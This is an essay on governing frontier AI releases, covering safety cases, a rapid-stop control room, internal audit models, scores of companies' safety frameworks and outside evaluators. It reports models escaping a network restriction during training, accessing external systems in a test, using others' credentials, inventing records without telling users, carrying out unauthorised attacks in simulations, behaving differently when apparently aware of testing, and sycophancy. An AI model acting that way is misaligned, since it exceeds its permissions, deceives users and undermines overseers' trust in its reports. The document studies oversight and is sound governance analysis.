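OpenAI now also reviews models before they are finished. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published the day it shelved GPT-6.1, argues that developers of the most advanced models should have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that a risk is acceptable, like those that nuclear and aviation companies prepare. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and concedes that it is difficult to make safety cases as rigorous for AI.

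An incident eight days earlier had shown the need for a way to stop training quickly. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a different model, which was supposed to work offline, got round a network restriction during training on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company had already paused its largest planned training run in August, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a cybersecurity test.

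In November, OpenAI described its new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Chinese technology site ITHome summarises the main points. The September halt lasted 11 days. Safety cases now require stronger evidence about a model's behaviour throughout training, which OpenAI accepts will slow its releases. A "Control Room" can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It works through the servers that run the models, so it does not depend on each research project having its own off switch.

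The new control shortens only the time between the instruction and the stop. If OpenAI spent most of the two and a half hours in September deciding what the alert meant, it would save more time by settling in advance who may give the instruction and on what evidence.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes the evidence used in such decisions. The company uses fixed tests for known faults, observations from training and real use (including replayed conversations), and AI "auditors" that change a model's tasks and surroundings to look for misconduct. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

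The document also gives reasons for caution about test scores. OpenAI found that models that often reason about being graded, surprisingly, respect warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better still tended to behave better in use, so the tests can be used to rank models even where their estimates of how often a fault will occur are inaccurate.

Most of the faults in this list are actions an agent takes within a task, such as exceeding its permissions, and they leave a record that a monitor can flag within minutes. A user's growing reliance on a chatbot triggers no alarm, so a company will review it only if someone regularly puts it on the agenda.

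### Internal audit

A release review assesses whether a model is good enough to release. Internal auditors check whether the review works, and they should have no part in building or approving the model.

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), several of them at Google, proposed a process for such audits in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. It has five stages:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the product is for, whom it could harm and which principles it should meet.
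2. **Mapping.** They work out who is involved in building it and who is responsible for what, partly by interviewing staff.
3. **Artifact collection.** They gather the documents that the developers should have produced, such as descriptions of the data and the model, and note what is missing.
4. **Testing.** They run their own tests and rank the risks by likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the principles from the scoping stage, write a plan to fix the problems and file a report.

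Raji and colleagues applied their audit to two imaginary products, including a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. Even a plain audit of this sort might have caught OpenAI's sycophancy problem in April 2025. Auditors would have found the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy at the scoping stage and, at the collection stage, that no launch test covered it. Interviews would have recorded the testers' unease. But the process takes time, and Raji and colleagues designed it for use before release. For harms that appear only in use, auditors would have to return at intervals and compare the scoping document with how people are using the product.

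In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) focuses more on whom the auditors answer to. He borrows a three-line model from corporate governance. The first line is the product teams, who manage risks day to day, and the second is a risk or compliance department that supports and challenges them. The third is internal audit, which is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. Schuett argues that internal auditors could identify ineffective risk management, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. He calls internal audit an obvious first step but accepts that it might not be enough.

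Few developers promise to hold internal reviews of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored 0% on internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also 0%, and only Anthropic described such a position in detail. Most frameworks leave unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto.

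All 12 companies scored between 0% and 10% on having a process for finding new kinds of risk. Amazon and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, suggest that testers who try to break a model may discover some, and Nvidia writes that it may test for "emerging risks". None describes a procedure for handling a risk that was not on its list. Most frameworks cover two to four dangers chosen in advance, usually including cyberattacks and weapons. They were never meant to deal with flattery or dependence, so a new harm of that sort falls outside them both because it is new and because it is not a catastrophe.

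Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, and Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies promise in these documents, so a company with good unwritten practices would do badly. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit that helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic replaced its framework after the assessment. The scores are more useful for comparing companies than as absolute measures. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% in governance, where the median is 20%. Most companies could therefore improve their governance a great deal by copying their competitors' existing commitments.

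### A review group for the insurer

A home insurer with one claims assistant doesn't need a board committee for it. Four people would do: the head of claims, the engineer who maintains the assistant, the data protection officer, and somebody who answers complaints and so hears about problems early. They could meet for an hour each month, and also before any change outside the agreed plan, and go through the same questions each time:

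- What has changed since the last approval, and what did the regression set show?
- Which customers would a wrong answer hurt most, and has anyone tested their questions?
- How many conversations fell outside the approved tasks, and what were they about?
- Has anything felt wrong to staff, even if there is no number to support it?
- Could we restore the approved version today?
- What have we decided not to test, and why?

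The group also agrees in advance when to suspend the assistant. If a customer in danger fails to reach an employee, the whole assistant stops. If nobody can establish which version is running, it stops until it has passed the regression set. After two confirmed false promises of payment in a week, it sends all questions about payment to staff.

A limit of one false promise would be too strict for the last rule. The insurer's tests could not rule out a rate of six false promises a month. At that rate, two or more would occur in about 40% of weeks, so the rule would soon take effect. At one a month, it would take effect in only about 2% of weeks, if staff notice every false promise.

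An insurer is more likely to act on a warning if it can suspend one task at a time. The assistant handles about 1,650 conversations a day. If each took an employee six minutes, suspending the whole assistant would require about 20 extra people, and the insurer would be tempted to put it off. If it suspended only payment questions, which number about 2,000 a month, employees would have to answer fewer than 70 a day, and one person can do that. Any employee on the claims desk should be able to suspend a task, but only the group should be able to restart it.

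### Reviewers on the company's payroll

All these reviewers, including internal auditors, work for the company that profits from the release. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for shelving GPT-6.1 but calls it negligent and naive to rely on any private company for such decisions. Customers had responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic, and he expects competitors that are behind to feel even more pressure to release models early. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

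A delay is certain to cost the company money in the current quarter, while any harm from a release is uncertain and falls mostly on other people. Even honest reviewers will therefore tend to read ambiguous evidence in favour of release, as OpenAI did in April 2025. Outsiders also see a biased sample of decisions, because a company can publicise the models it holds back and say little about the objections it overruled.

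Reviewers also choose which tests to rely on. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Mint reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found in simulations that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers. The tests differed, and Jackson notes that Astra often seemed aware of being in a simulation, so both findings may be right. But a reader who had only OpenAI's assessment would not have known about the apparent conflict.

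An auditor who reports to the board is harder for a product manager to overrule or dismiss. This independent reporting line protects against pressure from a single department, but the board still has an interest in the company's revenue. Such a reporting line would have helped in April 2025 only if the auditors had raised the matter before the launch.

Whistleblower protection addresses a different problem, the concealment of evidence. California's SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing critical safety risks when they report a substantial danger of catastrophe, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law would not help a tester worried about flattery, which falls far short of its threshold for catastrophe. GPT-4o's testers did not need it either, because their managers heard their doubts and overruled them.

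Outside assessors can examine the judgement made in an internal review. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that will give them access to some of the internal material its own researchers use, including unreleased models and training data. Apollo's terms, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, give a six-person team four months inside the company. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. It may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

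These terms are better than outsiders usually get, though thezvi argues that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive pledged in September. The assessors will study whether models work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect this, but not whether ChatGPT's users are becoming dependent on it. OpenAI agreed to the arrangement under political pressure, as ITPro points out, and might not renew it if that pressure eased.

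A legal duty would not depend on the company's goodwill. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois will be the first American state to require large developers of the most advanced models to undergo independent audits every year, starting in 2028. An annual audit would come too late to stop an update that causes harm within three days, but auditors could check whether the company kept a record of its testers' objections and what it did about them.

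If auditors mainly check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, a company that never promised to look for new risks will pass without having looked for any. Its managers would also have a reason to keep the framework vague, since auditors cannot show that a company broke a promise to "consider" something "as appropriate". A useful audit would start from the company's records of complaints, withdrawn updates and overruled objections, and use them to identify what the framework left out.

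Jackson would prefer governments to assess models and decide whether companies may release them. A government reviewer would have no sales to protect, which matters most when test results are bad and the question is whether to release the model anyway, as with GPT-6.1. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 had good test results, so a regulator would probably have approved it too, unless the regulator had required a test for sycophancy or asked the testers what they thought.
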